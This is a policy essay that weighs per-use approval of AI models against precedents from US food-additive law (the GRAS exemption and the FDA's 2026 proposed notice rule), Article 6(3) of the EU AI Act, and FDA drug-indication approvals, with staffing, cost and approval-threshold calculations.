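1,000 files × 500 hours ÷ 1,800 hours ≈ 280 full-time reviewers

The result is very sensitive to the definition of a use:

| Assumptions | Files a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 classes, one review per model | 1,000 | 280 |
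| 165 activities, every version | 6,600 | 1,800 |
| 2,000 activities, but only 50 hours for each model's later versions | 80,000 | 7,200 |
| 2,000 activities, every version in full | 80,000 | 22,200 |
| 3,000 tasks, every version in full | 120,000 | 33,300 |
| 2,000 activities, each with two kinds of user and two levels of autonomy | 320,000 | 88,900 |

The 500 hours is the least certain figure here. It is more than three months of one person's work, which seems excessive for drafting emails and may be too little for diagnosis. Companies also would not apply for every activity, so the 80,000 files are best understood as the work needed for what people can already do to stay legal, not as a forecast of applications.

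Shorter reviews for later versions would help a great deal. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a model with much the same architecture and data as an existing one might not have to count as new. But the developer would need to show that nothing relevant to the use had changed.

Grouping the activities cuts the number of files from 80,000 to 4,000, and reviewing once a year instead of at every release cuts it to 1,000. But three of the four versions released each year must then either wait for the annual review or go on sale under an older version's approval.

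A government could conceivably hire 22,000 reviewers for an industry it considers important enough. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

Producing enough decisions would be harder. Food regulators decide only a handful of comparable additive cases a year, so an AI regulator with narrowly defined entries would need to make thousands of decisions for each one of theirs.

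### Approvals for last year's model

More staff would not necessarily make the reviews fast enough. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5, according to its March report, which matches the assumed pace of four versions a year. Aspartame's approval for carbonated drinks took ten months. If approving a use of an AI model took that long, three newer versions would be out before the approval. If it took 24 months, which the FDA has given as its average for a direct food additive, about eight would be out.

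Five reviewers could read a 500-hour file in under three weeks. The delay comes from questions to the company, further tests, objections and the time needed to gather evidence. If a regulator wanted to see how pupils fared with a maths tutor over a school year, the model would be several versions out of date before the trial ended.

Some customers could tolerate the delay. A law firm can draft contracts well with last year's model, and keeping the same version lets people learn its faults. The delay does more harm when the new version corrects a dangerous mistake, because the default ban would keep the worse model in use until the better one was approved. A regulator could allow urgent fixes without a new review, but it would then have to decide which updates qualify, and developers would have a strong incentive to describe their updates as urgent fixes.

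### Chromium trioxide and the EU's chemicals law

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, already requires authorisation by use for some dangerous chemicals. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice struck down a broad authorisation for chromium trioxide in case C-144/21. An AI regulator that wrote broad entries to limit its workload would run a similar risk. If a court struck down an entry for office work, every company relying on it would need a narrower approval, and the regulator would receive all the applications it had avoided at once.

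## The GRAS exemption: companies deciding that no approval is needed

A regulator that cannot review 80,000 files a year will have to let some uses through without review. American food law has done this since 1958 by exempting substances that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. Congress had ingredients like vinegar and baking powder in mind, but most new substances now enter American food through the exemption. Under a practice called self-affirmation, a company can decide for itself that its substance qualifies, without telling the FDA.

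### Why Congress exempted table salt

Read literally, the 1958 ban would have required a petition for salt. *FDA's Approach to the GRAS Provision*, by Gaynor, Bonnette and colleagues at the FDA (2006), quotes what the agency's commissioner, George Larrick, told Congress at the time. He wanted an automatic exemption only for chemicals that competent experts recognised as safe for their intended use. Nobody would have to run studies on table salt, but the synthetic emulsifiers then common in processed foods would still need proof of safety.

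Congressman Dies of Texas thought the phrase was too vague. He asked, "If you go into the courthouse, who is an expert?" and how many experts would have to agree. Larrick replied that the FDA had used the same language for drugs since 1938 and had handled over 10,000 applications without trouble. This was a weak answer, because drug companies had sent those applications to the FDA, while a food company relying on the exemption would not have to send anything.

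The law sets a demanding test. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016) says food safety experts must commonly know that the substance is reasonably certain to be harmless under the conditions of its intended use. Their view must rest on generally available evidence, which ordinarily means published evidence, and unpublished studies can only corroborate it. FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* says the company also needs the same quantity and quality of evidence as an additive petition requires. Common use before 1958 can replace the studies, but FDA guidance notes that companies seldom rely on this today.

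So a GRAS substance should in theory have a stronger case for its safety than an approved additive, because the evidence must be public and experts must agree on it, but nobody outside the company has to check that these conditions are met.

The exemption also applies to a particular use of a substance, not to the substance in general. Caffeine has long counted as GRAS in cola, but companies then began adding it to alcoholic drinks, a different use with different dangers. The FDA learned of the practice partly from media reports, according to GAO's *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010), an audit for Congress. The agency later sent warning letters. An AI company could easily do the same by treating a model that is plainly safe for drafting letters as safe for whatever else its customers want.

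### From a public list to private decisions

Soon after the 1958 law passed, the FDA published a list of GRAS substances but said it would be impracticable to list them all. Companies could decide for themselves whether an unlisted substance was GRAS, and many wrote to the FDA for reassurance. Officials replied with informal opinion letters, which were often available only to the company that had asked. The FDA revoked these letters in 1970.

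The GRAS list included cyclamate sweeteners until 1969, when the FDA removed them after new research in the late 1960s raised questions about their safety. President Nixon ordered a review of the other GRAS substances, which outside scientists carried out over ten years. By GAO's count, they examined 422 substances that companies add directly to food and questioned the safety of 35. They expected the FDA to revoke GRAS status for 30 of these unless someone produced evidence of safety. One was carnauba wax, which had been used in food since 1900, but the reviewers could find no safety information on it.

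The FDA eventually affirmed 17 of the 35, including the wax. As of December 2009, it had issued no regulation on the other 18 and revoked none of them, and officials could not readily explain why.

In 1972 the FDA also created a formal route for substances outside the review. A company could petition the agency to affirm that a use was GRAS, and the FDA would publish the petition, take comments, review the evidence and issue a regulation. Canola oil went through this process. Petitioning was voluntary, and the process became slow. Gaynor and colleagues report that petitions completed after August 1990 generally took more than 72 months.

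The FDA's answer, proposed in 1997, was to replace the petition with a notice. A company sends in its conclusion and its reasons, and the agency replies with a letter instead of a regulation. The first 177 replies took 162 days on average. To get that speed, the FDA gave up affirming that a substance is GRAS. The best reply a company can now get is that the agency has no questions about the company's own conclusion.

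The FDA ran this programme for 19 years under a proposed rule. It issued the final rule in 2016 to comply with a settlement with the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group that had sued over the delay, according to *Federal Court Sides with FDA and Upholds GRAS Rule* (2021) by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The group and the Environmental Defense Fund then sued to overturn the rule, arguing that the FDA had unlawfully handed its duty to keep food safe to the companies it regulates.

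A federal judge rejected this and every other argument in 2021. Broderick (2021) noted in *Center for Food Safety et al v. Price et al* that the 1958 law does not require the FDA to review GRAS substances before sale, and that the agency can still act against a substance that does not qualify. Hogan Lovells adds that the law also does not address conflicts of interest, so the changes the groups wanted were a matter for Congress. Logan and Chan (2022), in *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra*, included the ruling in a collection of important food and drug cases because it left the GRAS system unchanged.

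### Petition, notice or silence

A company with a new ingredient therefore has three ways to get it into food.

| Route | Who decides | What the public can see | Typical wait | If the FDA has doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive petition | The FDA | The petition and the resulting regulation | About 24 months on average | The FDA can refuse to list the use |
| Voluntary GRAS notice | The company, with a reply from the FDA | The notice and the reply | 180 days, with a possible 90 more | The company can withdraw the notice |
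| Silence | The company | Nothing | None | The FDA may never hear of the use |

A company can move from one row of the table to a lower one. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI 2024), a consumer group, points out that a company can withdraw a petition or notice and then use the substance anyway, on its own judgement that it is GRAS. This is lawful only if the use meets the GRAS test, but the company again applies the test itself. GAO found that a company may go on selling even after the FDA has told it that its notice does not give a sufficient basis for GRAS status.

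According to GAO, companies sent the FDA 274 notices between 1998 and 2008. The agency had no questions about 211 of them (77 percent), found 16 inadequate and stopped evaluating 41 at the company's request. Companies later resubmitted 16 of the withdrawn notices and 6 of the inadequate ones. They did not resubmit the other 35, and nobody has to report whether those substances went into food.

Some doubtful cases never appear in the statistics. The FDA encourages companies to meet its staff before submitting anything, and a company that learns its evidence looks thin can decide not to file a notice. This advice helps honest companies, but a less scrupulous one can use it to avoid leaving a record.

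Companies that send the FDA a notice do so mainly because customers ask for one. A company that makes an ingredient usually sells it to food manufacturers, and some of them require or prefer ingredients that the FDA has looked at. This pressure is probably weaker when a company uses the ingredient in its own products. A company may also prefer not to send a notice because competitors could learn from it what the company is adding to which foods and in what amounts. In AI, a hospital might well refuse to buy a diagnostic tool without a letter from the regulator, but few people would demand one before using a consumer chatbot.

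### Who judged the safety of the new substances

GAO analysed the FDA's database of notices, examined 11 petitions from individuals and consumer groups about GRAS substances, and interviewed officials, companies, scientists and consumer groups. It could not determine how many substances had entered food without notice because FDA officials could not estimate the number. One international food company said it made about five GRAS decisions a year without telling the FDA, usually for new uses of substances already considered GRAS for other uses.

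*From Voluntary to Mandatory*, a law firm's briefing by Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues (2026), repeats the usual figure of at least 1,000 undisclosed substances as of 2011. This figure is best treated as an order of magnitude, because nobody could have counted substances that companies had no duty to report, and it is now fifteen years old.

The evidence on who makes the decisions is better. In 2013 Neltner, Alger and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of 451 GRAS notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer assessed safety in 22.4 percent of them, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13.3 percent, and an expert panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultant in the remaining 64.3 percent. No notice relied on assessors picked by an independent third party. The panels also shared members, and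 one person sat on 128 of the 290.

This does not show that the assessments were wrong, and the FDA went on to accept most of the notices. Two scientists told GAO that only a limited number of toxicologists know about food, and most of them will have worked for industry at some point. But the study covers only decisions that companies were willing to show the FDA. They are unlikely to have taken more care over independence in the decisions they did not disclose.

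The rules never included a good answer to Dies' question about who counts as an expert. The FDA checks its own advisers for financial conflicts, but a 2010 GAO report found that it had given companies no guidance on conflicts among their experts. An official at one firm that convenes expert panels said the firm did not ask panelists for financial disclosures. The FDA had also announced in 1997 that it would randomly audit companies' GRAS records, but it had not done so by the time of the GAO report. A follow-up review, *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020), found that the agency had addressed only a few of GAO's criticisms.

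The Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, a trade association, runs a stricter form of private assessment. A standing panel of eight academics assesses flavourings for its roughly 70 member companies. The panellists declare their financial interests and do not know which company submitted a substance. The association reported all of its more than 2,600 decisions since 1960 to the FDA, with the basis for each. Its members pay for the system, so it is not fully independent, but no company chooses the panellists who assess its substances.

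### Tara flour

A company's silence matters most when its product causes harm. In 2022 a meal company, Daily Harvest, sold frozen lentil and leek crumbles made with tara flour, a protein-rich powder from the seeds of a South American tree. The authorities counted 393 illnesses, some involving liver damage, and 133 hospitalisations. The FDA concluded in 2024, two years after the illnesses, that tara flour was an unapproved additive. Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026), another law firm's briefing, lists it among the cases the FDA now cites as reasons for reform.

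Tara flour was relatively easy to identify as the cause, because many people became seriously ill soon after eating the same product. GAO had warned that when a food contains many ingredients, investigators may be unable to link an illness to any one of them, particularly one they don't know is there. A substance that slightly raised the risk of heart disease over thirty years would be far harder to identify.

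Bad advice from an AI model will often cause harm that is hard to notice, more like the heart disease than the illnesses from the lentils. If a chatbot makes a thousand people a little slower to see a doctor, no hospital will notice a cluster of cases.

### The case for trusting companies

A serious defence of the exemption is that most substances that enter food through it are unremarkable. FDA officials told GAO that they were not very worried about undisclosed substances, since GRAS ingredients generally pose a low risk. The review that followed the cyclamate affair partly supports them. The scientists raised no safety question about 387 of the 422 substances, or 92 percent, and many of their doubts about the rest came from missing data rather than signs of harm.

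Reviewers are also scarce. The FDA answered 79 percent of notices within 180 days from 1998 to 2004, but only 44 percent from 2005 to 2008, after budget limits and the loss of key staff. If every new enzyme and flavouring had needed a petition, the additives that deserved close review would have waited even longer. *Generally recognized as safe (GRAS)* (2004), a defence of the system in a toxicology journal, argues that the outside experts' judgement is no better or worse than the FDA's and is often faster.

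Finally, if a substance that a company judged to be GRAS turns out not to be, food containing it is adulterated, and the government can seize the food, seek an injunction or prosecute. Injured customers can also sue. A large company with a famous brand has strong reasons to avoid harming its customers.

I think that is right about quick and obvious harm.

The threat of lawsuits does much less to prevent harm that is slow or hard to trace. Trans fats are the clearest example. Companies treated the partially hydrogenated oils that contain them as GRAS for decades. A consumer group petitioned the FDA in 2004 to act on the evidence linking trans fats to heart disease, but the agency did not withdraw the oils' GRAS status until 2015. These oils were neither new nor secret, so mandatory notices would not have solved the problem unless someone also reviewed old decisions.

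### FDA's proposed rule of August 2026

Companies have been able to add new ingredients without informing the FDA "for nearly 70 years", according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026). On 11 August 2026 the agency published a proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), that would require a company relying on the exemption to send a notice unless an exception applied. The exceptions include uses for which the FDA has already replied that it has no questions.

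The proposed rule would require companies to notify the FDA, but not to get its approval. A company could start selling a substance before it sent the notice and keep selling it while the FDA reviewed the notice, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026). The agency would aim to spend up to 45 days checking that a notice was complete and 180 days reviewing it, with two possible extensions of 90 days each. The public could be eating the substance throughout this process, which could take 405 days. In October, Sherman reported in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (2026) that officials were still stressing that the exemption from premarket approval would remain.

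The proposal would close one gap, because a company that asked the FDA to stop evaluating its notice would no longer count as having notified. But failing to notify would have little consequence. It would not make the food unlawful, and the FDA would only consider it when choosing which substances to review after they reach the market. Reynolds and colleagues add that companies would not have to hand over the underlying safety data, so the FDA might see a company's reasoning without all the evidence for it.

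For substances already on sale, the FDA proposes a streamlined submission, which HHS, the US health department, says would help the agency set priorities for later review. The company would give its name, the substance, the foods it is used in and the amounts, and proof that it was selling the substance before the rule took effect. It would not have to give evidence of safety. The FDA expects about 155 of these filings in a year, according to Kelley Drye, but thinks more than 1,000 substances might be eligible. If both figures are right and each filing covers one substance, most of the eligible substances would stay off the public list. CSPI (2026) called the proposal an important step but criticized its weak enforcement and a "major gap" for chemicals already in food.

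It is also unclear whether the FDA has the power to do this. Its officials told GAO in 2010 that they would need authority from Congress to require notices, and in 2016 the agency wrote that it lacked "express statutory authority" to do so, as AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) points out. The FDA now relies on its general powers to enforce the additive rules efficiently. The 2021 ruling that voluntary notices are lawful does not settle the matter, because mandatory notices could also be lawful. That ruling also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court has since abolished the doctrine, so the FDA will have to persuade judges that its new reading is the best one.

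Comments are due by 9 December 2026, and the rule cannot become final before 2027. Mandatory notices would start 18 months after the rule took effect, in late 2028 at the earliest. Congress could act sooner or go further. One Senate bill would make a GRAS substance unlawful unless it appeared on an FDA list, and another would require the FDA to review all GRAS substances. In its budget request for 2027, the FDA asks Congress for the power to require authorisation before sale, which is close to the power many people assume it already has.

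### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The closest thing to GRAS in AI law is Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. The Act lists uses that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets welfare benefits. A provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls under a listed use. The system is then exempt from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight.

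The provider has to fit the system into at least one of four categories: systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

A company that receives 2,000 job applications might use several kinds of software to handle them. A tool that converts every CV to the same file format performs a narrow procedural task, and nobody would want a regulator to spend time on it. A tool that scores the applicants is high-risk. A tool that cuts each CV down to five lines for the recruiter falls in between. Its maker would call this preparatory work, but the recruiter may read only those five lines, and leaving out a career break or a second degree could decide who gets an interview.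 The maker is the first to decide whether its own product is high-risk, and it saves money if it decides that the product is not.

This is looser than GRAS in one respect, because the provider does not have to show that outside experts agree or that the evidence is public. But it is much tighter in others, since the provider must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, give it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in a public EU database. National authorities can overrule the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. For most listed uses, the Act lets providers check their own compliance even when a system is high-risk, so the exemption mostly frees them from duties rather than from the need for a regulator's approval.

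In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would have deleted the registration duty for systems exempt under Article 6(3). Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and produce it on request. But an authority can only request the file on a system it knows about, so the change would have recreated the FDA's problem almost exactly. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted the duty restored, and its May 2026 agreement with the European Parliament kept it. The same package postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so there is no real record yet of how companies use the exemption.

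### An exemption for AI uses

A use-by-use regime for AI would also need an exemption. Without one, the beekeeper would have to wait for approval before using AI to plan her hive inspections. The GRAS test would be a poor model for this exemption. Experts could generally recognise salt as safe because people had eaten it for thousands of years, but a new version of a leading AI model may be current for only three months. That is barely enough time to publish a study of it, and too little for a profession to reach a consensus. It would be better to base an AI exemption on how much damage a use could do if the model got it badly wrong, which experts can judge without knowing much about the latest version.

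The regulator could then exempt classes of plainly minor uses itself, with no paperwork required. Companies would claim an exemption only for uses near sensitive subjects such as health, hiring or credit, and the claim should have no legal effect until the company has registered it. This condition is the main thing missing from the FDA's proposal, under which an unregistered substance stays lawful. A legislature would have to write the condition into the original statute, because an agency may lack the power to add it decades later.

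A company should also not be able to choose its own assessors or avoid the consequences of an unfavourable finding. The regulator could assign assessors from a standing pool, paid from a common fee, and where practical not tell them whose product they are assessing. Concealing this is harder for AI than for flavourings, because testers can often recognise a model by its style. If the assessors or the regulator find the company's case inadequate, or the company withdraws it, the use should need full approval from then on. Otherwise, companies that had failed to justify the exemption could claim it again.

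A company's claim that a use is exempt would need to expire. The FDA left 18 questionable substances unresolved for almost thirty years, partly because nothing forced it to act. If an exemption lapsed after, say, a year, or earlier when a new version changed the model's behaviour in that use, the company would lose the exemption through delay and so have a reason to bring new evidence.

All of this takes staff, but far fewer than reviewing everything. The earlier example assumed 2,000 activities, ten models and four versions a year, with 500 hours for a full review. Suppose the regulator exempts 1,600 of those activities as minor, companies claim exemptions for 300, and the other 100 need approval. Suppose also that each notice takes two hours to read, and the regulator audits one in twenty notices as thoroughly as a full application.

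100 activities × 40 versions × 500 hours = 2,000,000 hours

300 activities × 40 versions × 2 hours = 24,000 hours

5% of 12,000 notices × 500 hours = 300,000 hours

2,324,000 hours ÷ 1,800 hours ≈ 1,290 full-time reviewers

Reviewing every file in full would take about 22,200 reviewers, compared with 1,290 under this system. Most of the saving comes from the 1,600 activities that the regulator exempts without reviewing any particular model, so a mistake in defining those classes would matter more than a mistake in any single review. The FDA's unperformed audits suggest that a government short of money would be most tempted to cut the audits, although they account for only about 170 of the 1,290 reviewers.

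Auditors would have to look at how customers use a product, not just at how the company describes it. A company that wants to avoid review will rarely lie outright about its software. It is more likely to describe a tool that ranks job applicants as one that organises them, and that description may even be true when the company files the notice.

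## Drug indications: the evidence for one approved use and the price of requiring it

A use that isn't exempt needs evidence. Drug regulators have the most experience judging evidence for one use at a time. They approve a drug for an indication, meaning a named disease and group of patients. The indication goes on the drug's label, the approved text that also gives the dose and warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes, but a company must submit new evidence to add a second disease to the label.

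### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 an American company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but not evidence that it worked. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so a company could start selling a drug because a reviewer had failed to act in time.

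Thalidomide nearly reached American pharmacies this way. Doctors in many countries gave the sedative to pregnant women for nausea, and the FDA received an application for it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected an estimated 10,000 or more babies.

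Congress responded in 1962 by ending automatic approval and requiring companies to prove that their drugs work. Thalidomide is a good argument for the first change but an odd one for the second, because the drug's defect was that it was unsafe, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the 1938 law.

### Imatinib, from the laboratory to a second disease

Imatinib, a cancer drug that Novartis sells as Gleevec, shows what a company has to do for each indication. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, a genetic fault produces an abnormal enzyme that makes white blood cells multiply. Chemists looked for a molecule to block the enzyme and found imatinib, which killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Trials in people began in 1998, after safety studies in animals.

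A phase 1 trial gives rising doses to a small group, mainly to check safety. In imatinib's unusually encouraging phase 1 trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who had the early, chronic form of the disease and took at least 300 mg a day. Interferon, the standard treatment, had already failed them. Phase 2 trials look for an effect in more patients. Imatinib had three, with about a thousand patients in total. A phase 3 trial normally compares the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo in a large group of patients divided at random.

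Novartis applied for approval of imatinib before it had phase 3 results, and the FDA approved the drug in May 2001 after about ten weeks. The label covered patients with advanced disease and patients for whom interferon had failed, but not newly diagnosed patients, who could take interferon instead. The phase 3 trial enrolled 1,106 newly diagnosed patients. After 18 months, tests could no longer detect the abnormal chromosome in 76 percent of those on imatinib, compared with 15 percent of those on interferon and a second drug. The FDA then extended the label to cover new diagnoses.

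Meanwhile Novartis had applied for approval to treat a second disease, a rare tumour of the digestive tract in which a related enzyme is at fault. The FDA approved this use in February 2002 based on one trial with 147 patients and no control group, since chemotherapy hardly ever shrank these tumours. The molecule, the factory and much of the safety record were the same, so the new evidence was mostly about the new disease.

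Adding uses in this way is now routine. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that expanded a drug's indications based on surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood count, that stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer.

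### One trial or two

The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The statute defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label under the conditions of use stated there. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, explains that without controls, nobody can separate the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect or biased observation.

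The FDA can approve a drug only if there is proof that it works and the FDA finds that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency can therefore approve a cancer drug that makes patients' hair fall out, but not a food additive that does the same.

For decades the FDA took "substantial evidence" to mean two trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results in a related disease, and this exception became common. More than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, the kind on which an approval mainly rests, according to BioPharma Dive. Among all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024, Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the most common number of studies per approval was one from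 2017 onward.

In February 2026 the FDA made one pivotal trial, previously the exception, its default basis for approving a drug. Prasad and Makary announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), when Makary was the agency's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biological drugs. Under the June draft guidance, a company can either combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from trials of a related disease or drug, or run one highly persuasive trial and support it with early-phase data. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the FDA might now have to justify asking for a second trial. Comments on the draft closed on 22 September 2026. The draft is not binding, and the statute has not changed.

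Requiring a second trial reduces the number of ineffective drugs that pass by luck. Trials commonly use a threshold that gives a drug with no effect a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Out of 10,000 such drugs, about 250 would pass one trial and about 6 would pass two.

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625

How much this matters depends on what share of the drugs being tested are effective. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of which work, and a trial detects a working drug 80 percent of the time.

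One trial: 80 working drugs pass, and 900 × 0.025 ≈ 23 useless ones

Two trials: 64 working drugs pass, and 900 × 0.000625 ≈ 1 useless one

If the regulator required one trial, about 22 percent of the approved drugs would be useless. Requiring two would reduce that to about 1 percent, but the regulator would reject 36 working drugs instead of 20. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, only 3 percent of those that passed a single trial would be useless. Prasad and Makary rely on this last case, arguing that companies now understand a drug's biology well before they test it on patients, so fewer useless drugs reach a trial.

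*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials raised concerns about how the FDA developed and announced its single-trial policy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that Prasad and Makary predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence. Kaplan worries that having fewer studies, with more of them sponsored by industry, weakens the evidence. Prasad and Makary answer that two bad trials are no better than one, and that reviewers can examine a trial's design more closely when they have only one to read.

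Even under the new policy, an AI model would probably need two trials. Prasad and Makary say the FDA may still ask for a second trial when a product has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action", or when the first measures a short-term or surrogate outcome. The first condition fits general purpose AI, which can do many things for reasons its developers only partly understand.

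Under the draft guidance, a trial for one disease can support an application for another if the two diseases, the drug's action in them and the outcomes measured are similar enough. The FDA can also approve a drug for children with no new trial of its effect when the disease takes the same course in children as in adults and responds to the drug in the same way. An AI regulator could let evidence about a model's work on employment contracts count towards its approval for leases. But the FDA can make these inferences because it knows something about the biology, whereas a model that is good at one task may be surprisingly bad at a similar one.

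### What an approval costs

Prasad and Makary estimate that one pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and that bringing a drug to market takes well over seven years. The FDA's fee for a new drug application with clinical data is small by comparison, at about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and a later application to add an indication carries no fee. The agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application, or six months for a priority one, so research and trials take up most of the seven years. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, with estimates ranging from roughly 8 to 14 percent.

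Estimates of the total cost per drug differ by a factor of four. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University estimated $2.6 billion, using confidential data from ten companies. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public accounts and found a median just under $1 billion. Prasad and Sham Mailankody found a median of $648 million in 2017 for ten cancer drugs from small companies. Much of the gap comes from which companies the researchers chose and how they counted failures and the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. For example, if each candidate costs $100 million to develop and one in ten succeeds, the cost per successful drug is $1 billion once failures are included. If investors also want 10 percent a year for an average wait of seven years, it rises to about $1.95 billion.

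Spending on the successful drug alone: $100 million

With nine failures: $1 billion

With the cost of capital: $1 billion × 1.1⁷ ≈ $1.95 billion

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Hinton's billion dollars is a reasonable figure for a new drug, but a large part of it covers failures and waiting. The cost of a trial is a better guide to the cost of approving one more use of an existing product. If 100 uses of a model each needed one trial at the lowest drug price, the total would be $3 billion, and the next version might require the same spending again. Many AI trials would cost far less, since a company can tell within days whether a contract is good, but a trial of a maths tutor would still take a school year.

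### When to approve

The evidence never settles the matter completely, so a regulator needs a rule for deciding when it is good enough. Suppose a product is safe with probability p. If it is safe, approval brings a benefit B, and if it is not, approval does a net harm H. Rejection brings nothing either way. Approval is then worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H ÷ (B + H)

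If a safe product's benefit is B = 1 and an unsafe product's harm is H = 9, the bar for approval is a 9 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.9 probability of being safe. A product with a 95 percent chance of being safe has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the regulator should approve it. At 85 percent, the value is 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5, so the regulator should refuse. If a mistake in a contract did only as much harm as a good contract did good, the bar for contracts would be 0.5. A model with an 80 percent chance of being safe at each task should then get approval for contracts but not for medical advice, where the bar is 0.9, and this is the argument for approving uses separately.

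This rule assumes that the regulator must decide now and for good. Usually it can ask for another test. Suppose the test shows for certain whether the product is safe, costs 0.05, and delays sales long enough to lose a tenth of the benefit. For the product with a 95 percent chance of being safe:

Approve now: 0.5

Test first: 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.805

The regulator should order the test even though the product already meets the threshold for approval. Testing is the best choice when p is between about 0.06 and 0.98. Above that range the regulator should approve the product immediately, and below it the regulator should refuse it outright.

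Delay can reverse this if a newer version is about to replace the product, because waiting for the same test might then use up nine tenths of the benefit. The threshold for immediate approval falls back to about 0.90, and the test is worth ordering only if p is between 0.5 and 0.90. A long trial may therefore be sensible for a drug that will sell for twenty years but wasteful for a model that will be current for three months.

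The size of H also depends on whether anyone can stop the harm once it starts. Suppose the harm would build up at 1 a year for nine years if nobody stopped it. If the regulator can spot the problem and withdraw the product after one year, H is 1 and the bar drops to 0.5. If there is an even chance that withdrawal will be impossible, perhaps because hospitals have let go the staff who used to do the work, H averages 5 and the bar is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. A regulator that can reliably withdraw approvals can therefore grant them more readily, but the slow removals of food additives suggest that few regulators should assume they can withdraw approvals reliably.

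### Is the FDA too strict?

FDA officials face more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market think tank FEE, argues that newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while those who die because a good one was delayed are "buried in an invisible graveyard." An official who wants to keep her job will therefore be too cautious.

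In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by the 1962 drug law. He used the pattern of earlier years to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and compared this with the number that did. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and he found little sign that the drugs the law kept out were worse than the ones it let in. He concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines. Other researchers found that useful drugs often reached Britain years before the US, a delay that became known as the drug lag.

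Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too, so the law could not explain the whole decline. Peltzman treated doctors' and patients' willingness to keep buying a drug as evidence that it worked, which assumes they can tell whether a drug works. The 1962 law required the FDA to review drugs approved under the previous law, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, even though people had been buying them for years. The drug lag was probably real, but this is strong evidence that the market did not remove ineffective drugs by itself.

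Later researchers asked the question for each disease rather than in general. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, pointed out that the standard 2.5 percent threshold is arbitrary because it came from manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does far less harm than denying a dying patient a good drug. They used data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects and of rejecting one that works. They also counted the harm to patients who get an ineffective treatment during the trial. Then they calculated the trial size and threshold that would minimise the total expected harm.

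The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) found that the best significance threshold for pancreatic cancer drugs was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the usual one, because patients with no other treatment lose little by trying a drug that turns out to be useless. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the FDA's was too lax. The 2015 version gave 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 percent for hypertensive heart disease.

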